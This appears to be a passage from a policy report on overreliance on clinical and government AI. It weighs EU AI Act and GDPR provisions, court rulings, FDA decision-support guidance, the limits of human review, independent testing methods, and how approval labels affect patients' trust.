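As with the vignettes, frequent AI errors in these experiments make scepticism look more valuable than it may be in practice. Suppose a new design leads doctors to accept 40% of wrong advice instead of 50%, and 85% of right advice instead of 90%. For simplicity, assume that doctors who reject wrong advice always decide correctly and those who reject right advice always decide wrongly.

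| Wrong recommendations among 1,000 | Errors the design prevents | Errors the design causes |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 25 |
| 333 | 33 | 33 |
| 20 | 2 | 49 |

The design appears very effective in an experiment where half the advice is wrong. In a hospital where 2% is wrong, it does more good than harm only if accepting wrong advice is at least 25 times as harmful as rejecting right advice. That could be true of a warning about a stroke, but it is very unlikely to be true of a choice between two similar antibiotics.

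Applying the same design only to the 110 recommendations with a red light would prevent about one error and cause about five. It would then be worthwhile if following wrong advice were a little more than four times as harmful as rejecting right advice, which is a much easier condition to meet. Doctors could do better still if the red light prompted them to gather new evidence, such as a repeated blood test, because the result would help them keep right advice as well as reject wrong advice.

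## What laws and independent testing require

Most hospitals that ask doctors for their own answer before showing them an AI's advice, or put a warning light beside that advice, do so by choice. Lawmakers can make precautions mandatory by requiring evidence about a system, such as its accuracy on particular groups of patients, so that buyers don't have to rely on the developer's reputation. They can also require a person to review the system's output, but this protects patients only if that person notices the errors.

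### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they belong to products that already need safety certification, including many medical devices (Annex I). Others are high-risk because of what they are used for, such as policing, deciding on public benefits or triaging emergency patients (Annex III).

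Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the developer to give instructions to the organisation using the system. These must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may cause harm and, where appropriate, how well it works for specific groups. A hospital could then compare these figures with the system's results for its own patients. But the developer supplies the figures, and Article 13 does not oblige anyone to show them to patients.

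Article 14 requires developers to design a system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to interpret its output, override it and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is a weak safeguard, since the doctors in the first Pakistani trial had 20 hours of training in evaluating AI and still did worse when the advice contained errors. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. For remote facial recognition, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but a lookalike may fool them both, and the law allows exceptions for policing and border control.

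Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor how the system performs, and report serious incidents. They must also tell people when an Annex III system helps to make a decision about them. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, says overseers need the authority and technical means to switch a system off, and recommends a set procedure for overriding it. The nurse in Sacramento lacked this authority and needed a physician's approval to ignore a sepsis alert.

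Under Article 86, a person can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision that harms her health, safety or rights. The text, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, covers only Annex III systems. A patient could therefore request an explanation if triage software ranked her as less urgent, but generally not if an AI device misread her scan.

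| Article | What it relies on | Date of application |
|---|---|---|
| 13: information for the organisation using the system | Evidence from the developer | 2 December 2027 for Annex III, 2 August 2028 for Annex I |
| 14: design for human oversight | A human reviewer | Same dates |
| 26: duties of the organisation using the system | A human reviewer, monitoring and incident reports | Same dates |
| 86: explanation of a decision | An account given to the person affected | 2 August 2026, but with unclear effect |

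As of December 2026, Articles 13, 14 and 26 do not yet apply. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, mainly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. The same law replaced a duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a weaker duty to support their learning. It did not postpone Article 86, as the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use its right to an explanation before then.

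Systems already on the market are exempt from the new duties unless their design changes significantly. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that a company can keep selling new units of an unchanged model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A benefits agency could therefore run an old risk model, like the one in the Dutch scandal, for more than three years without meeting these requirements, though it would still have to obey privacy and discrimination law. Medical AI must still meet the EU's older rules on medical devices.

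### What a person can demand to know

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. Where the exception is a contract or consent, people can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Another article entitles them to meaningful information about the logic involved.

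In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. A lender had turned down a woman after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it calculated such scores, but it kept the weights of the different factors secret and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman could not have got a full explanation from either company, since the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA denied deciding anything.

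The SCHUFA judgment makes the degree of reliance on a score legally relevant. If a lender rejects 97 of every 100 people with a poor score, it would struggle to argue that its staff merely take the score into account. But the court set no threshold and the case concerned credit, so it is not yet clear how closely a doctor would have to follow a risk score before the same reasoning applied.

In February 2025 the court ruled further on what a company must explain about an automated decision. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. A complex formula would not meet this requirement, but it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have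 changed the result, for example that she would have passed with an income €300 higher.

Dun & Bradstreet argued that a fuller answer would reveal trade secrets. The court said that a company making this argument must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The woman may therefore never see the formula, but national law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

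These rights help people correct mistakes about themselves, such as a debt that belongs to someone with the same name, but they reveal little about how often the system is wrong. Someone who learns that a higher income would have changed her score still does not know whether people with her income usually pay their bills, which only records of many customers could show. The rights may also change, since the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendments were still under negotiation when the AI Act's new timetable became law in July 2026.

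### The American exemption for advice a doctor can review

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require companies to submit medical software for review before they sell it if the software counts as a device. Under a 2016 law, software does not count as a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces, it must work from ordinary medical information, and it must support a health professional's decision. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

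The FDA revised its interpretation of these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 6 January and reissued on 29 January. The guidance is final but not legally binding. The text, transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), recommends that developers describe in plain language their general method, their data and the results of their clinical studies, and that the software point out missing or unexpected patient information. The FDA therefore asks for evidence as well as a reviewer, but it does not check that evidence before a hospital starts using the product, because exempt software is not a device.

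The main change is that the FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) explains that under the 2022 version, only software offering a list of options could qualify for the exemption.

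Software can still count as a medical device if it supports urgent decisions. In their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) describe a program that predicts future heart problems from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA would not regulate that program, but one that predicted the same problems within the next 24 hours would remain a device, as would a sepsis alarm. The FDA reasons that automation bias grows when a professional has no time to consider other information.

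The boundary is less clear in practice. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA did not say when a decision becomes "time-critical". *Bridging the gap*, a viewpoint in *The Lancet Digital Health*, says that health systems know some of their software falls under FDA oversight, but that unclear rules and light enforcement let existing practice continue.

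Supporters of lighter oversight argue that strict rules delay useful tools. Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA from 2017 to 2019, wrote in an article hosted by the think tank AEI that the agency's policy under him exempted software that explained its recommendations, and that the 2022 guidance tightened that policy. Regulatory Focus quotes his warning that the stricter policy could burden "one of the most high-impact applications" of AI, combining the many kinds of data in a patient's record. Critics also told the FDA that requiring lists of options forced developers to invent choices where medical guidelines recommended only one. The radiology experiment with GPT-4 partly supports them, because radiologists followed wrong advice more often when it came as a list of five diagnoses.

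The exemption is open to objection because it relies on the doctor's review, the step at which automation bias occurs. The Pakistani doctors lost accuracy even with 75 minutes for six cases, although the FDA treats lack of time as the main danger. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* argues that a doctor cannot review the real basis of a language model's recommendation, since the explanation the model writes need not reflect how it reached the answer. The model may also cite a genuine study that does not support its claim, and the doctor would find this out only by reading the study.

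In *After FDA’s pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, Goodman and Morgan (2026) welcome the prospect of cheaper and easier access to care but doubt that explainable, traceable output is enough. They want studies of how much information a doctor should receive, when, and in what form.

FDA authorisation does not guarantee strong evidence, and patients would nearly always be wrong to take it as proof that an AI device improves health. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that researchers led by a team at MIT examined 1,357 authorised AI devices and found that only three had been tested for whether they improved patients' health. Many of the others had been tested for accuracy, and better outcomes are a demanding standard for some devices, such as a program that measures a tumour.

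A separate American rule comes closer to letting buyers judge AI tools by evidence instead of reputation. Adopted in late 2023, it has since January 2025 required developers of certified health-record software to disclose 31 facts about each predictive AI tool, including its training data, external validation and tests of fairness. In January 2026 the health department proposed abolishing these disclosures, known as "model cards". ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, from the office responsible, says the wider set of changes would cut costs for developers and healthcare providers. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), an essay by Michael Craige, head of the company Precoh, adds that officials saw little evidence that the cards were clinically useful. Craige replies that the cards let a hospital's buyers compare products and were never meant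 mainly for doctors at the bedside. Without them, he argues, each hospital must ask every vendor for the facts itself. The proposal was not yet final when Craige wrote in August 2026, and the latest available sources do not report a final rule.

### Can a reviewer make a flawed system acceptable?

Ben Green (2022) studied 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect, because they miss the algorithm's errors and often override it when it is right. The policies also legitimise systems that agencies should perhaps never have adopted, because an agency can answer complaints by pointing to the human who makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame that person instead of those who chose the system.

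Green proposed that an agency should first have to show that an algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that people can oversee it as intended. The public should then be able to examine the agency's case and reject it. Under this approach, the Medicare pilot's promise that a clinician reviews every refusal would be weak evidence of effective oversight until someone measured how many wrong refusals the clinicians catch.

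Defenders of human review can reply that it works when reviewers have enough time, authority and information. Adam Hart had seen the dialysis catheter and was willing to refuse an order, and a doctor with the authority to change the treatment overheard him. The reviewers in Baltimore County cancelled the false gun alert within two minutes because they could see the picture. In the sepsis experiment, critical care physicians who saw a single recommendation chose better treatments than the AI recommended.

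This reply answers Green only if somebody checks that the conditions hold. The easiest one to check is reviewers' time. Two of the Medicare contractors refused more than 20,000 requests in three months. If a careful review takes 15 minutes, those refusals would have taken at least 5,000 hours, or about ten clinicians working on them full time. A regulator could compare that figure with the companies' staffing records. It could also insert known errors into the reviewers' caseload, with safeguards so that no patient suffers, and count how many they catch, which would give human oversight a measured error rate, as the software has.

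### What an adequate test involves

An independent test begins with external validation. Testers who do not work for the developer decide what counts as an error, then run a fixed version of the system on patients from other hospitals. Hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis model before any large test of this kind had been published. The correct answers for a test can be hard to establish. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) discusses software that identifies plasma cells, which doctors count to diagnose a blood cancer. Specialists disagree about borderline cells, so 94% accuracy may only mean 94% agreement with whoever labelled the cells. Overall accuracy can also mislead when the important cells are rare. If 5% of the cells are plasma cells, a program that never identifies one is 95% accurate.

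The testers then report results by subgroup, which requires many patients. If a system makes no errors on 30 patients from a group, its true error rate in that group could still be nearly 10%. The testers would need about 300 patients without an error to be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1%. If the group makes up a tenth of all patients, they would have to test about 3,000 people or recruit extra patients from it. The groups should include types of disease as well as types of people because, as Gitau points out, a good average can hide failures on the unusual cells found in aggressive cancers.

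Next, each hospital runs a silent trial. The software makes predictions for current patients, but the staff treating them do not see its output, and the testers later compare the predictions with what happened. This reveals local problems, such as a laboratory that records results in different units, before they can hurt anyone. If 2% of patients develop sepsis, a hospital that sees 100 patients a day would need about 50 days to collect 100 cases, enough to estimate the share the software detects to within about eight percentage points.

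A silent trial cannot show whether staff will overrely on the system, because they never see its advice. To find out, the hospital has to switch the system on for some wards or shifts and compare them with others. *Generative AI as a bounded elicitation and evidence-synthesis layer for pain assessment* lists useful measures for such studies, including how often clinicians override the system, false alerts, time to treatment, harm to patients and staff workload. The aim is to learn whether the AI adds anything to ordinary care, which cannot be judged from its accuracy alone.

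Monitoring has to continue after release, since patients, equipment and the software change. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* warns that evidence for one version of a model does not automatically hold for a modified one. A hospital could have experts check 100 randomly chosen outputs a month, including cases with no alert. If the usual error rate is 2%, they would find five or more errors by chance in about one month in 20. If the rate rose to 6%, they would find that many in nearly three months out of four. Patients' outcomes alone are a poor guide after release, because a correct warning can look like a false alarm when it leads to early antibiotics and the patient never develops sepsis.

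Finally, hospitals and developers publish serious incidents, with the software version and its number of uses. The number of uses matters because ten injuries in 1,000 uses call for a different response than ten in a million. Article 26 of the AI Act will require organisations to report serious incidents to the developer and the authorities, but not to the public.

### Who pays, and who sees the results

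Developers usually pay for the tests they need to sell a product. In the EU, makers of riskier medical devices also choose and pay the private body that certifies them, which gives that body some reason to avoid being known as the strictest. Hospitals pay for local trials and monitoring, and a small hospital may have nobody who can run them. A hospital that runs a good test bears the whole cost, even though all the product's other customers benefit if the hospital publishes the results.

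Hospitals would spend less time on testing if they shared the work. If 500 hospitals each spent 200 hours testing the same product, they would spend 100,000 hours in total. One independent test of 5,000 hours, followed by 50 hours of local checks at each hospital, would take 30,000 hours. Taxpayers could fund the shared test, or developers could pay a fee to regulators, who would choose the testers.

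Access to data is as much of an obstacle as money. Goodman and Morgan point out that companies will hold much of the data on new AI tools, so independent researchers can study it only if the companies choose to share it. A contract may also stop a hospital from sharing its findings. Craige suggests that developers publish the facts on the model cards in machine-readable form, with a separate record for each version, so that hospitals, insurers and accreditors can check them continuously.

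### Does a label calibrate trust?

A label might inform the many patients who would not read a validation study. In the experiment reported in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, 340 American patients imagined that their doctor had recommended a smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. They saw 16 pairs of labels and said which device in each pair they would trust more. Eight pieces of information varied across the labels.

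| Information on the label | Compared with | Change in the chance of being trusted, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory approval | No mention of approval | +19.3 |
| High performance | Low performance | +16.6 |
| Oversight by a healthcare provider | No mention of oversight | +15.5 |
| Benefit over usual care | No mention of benefit | +14.1 |
| Patients opt in to data sharing | Patients must opt out | +9.0 |
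| Endorsement by experts | No mention of endorsement | +7.3 |
| External validation | Internal validation only | +2.8 |
| Proactive safety audits | Audits after problems occur | +0.1 (not significant) |

External validation barely affected participants' responses, although it is one of the best reasons to believe a performance figure. Participants may not have known what the term meant. Both labels also mentioned some validation, so they differed less than the approval labels did. The participants were volunteers from a research registry and most had a university degree, so the general public might respond differently. Participants who were better at reading health information responded more strongly to both approval and performance.

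People trust a device more when its label mentions a doctor's review, whether or not the doctor catches any errors. This supports part of Green's worry.

A label calibrates trust only if it leads people to trust better systems more. A performance figure can do this if it is accurate and applies to patients like the reader. Patients see the same approval mark on every approved device, so its value depends on how strict the certifier is. Suppose 60 of 100 systems are good, and a certifier approves 54 of them. If it also approves 8 of the 40 poor systems, 87% of approved systems are good. If it approves 32 of the poor ones, only 63% are good, barely more than the 60% among all systems. Bracic and colleagues found that FDA approval and Mayo Clinic certification raised the appeal of an AI visit equally, although the two might have tested very different things.

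An approval mark therefore moves much of the trust from the developer to the certifier. That can still be an improvement, because journalists, researchers and courts can watch one certifier more easily than more than a thousand products. Knowles and Richards (2021) argue in *The Sanction of Authority* that members of the public cannot assess all the AI systems that affect them, and often do not know they have encountered one. In their view, people can reasonably trust AI in general only if they can see regulators setting rules and punishing those who break them, and if outsiders can audit the documentation.

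Doctors may check a system's answers less when it has an approval mark. Gitau warns that approval gives a system an authority that encourages automation bias. The mark is also the same for every answer, so a doctor can't use it to tell which ones are wrong, whereas the coloured light in the second Pakistani trial varied from one recommendation to the next. A certifier could reduce the risk by printing the error rate for each main group of patients beside its mark, and by publishing how many systems it rejects and how many of those it approved later failed.
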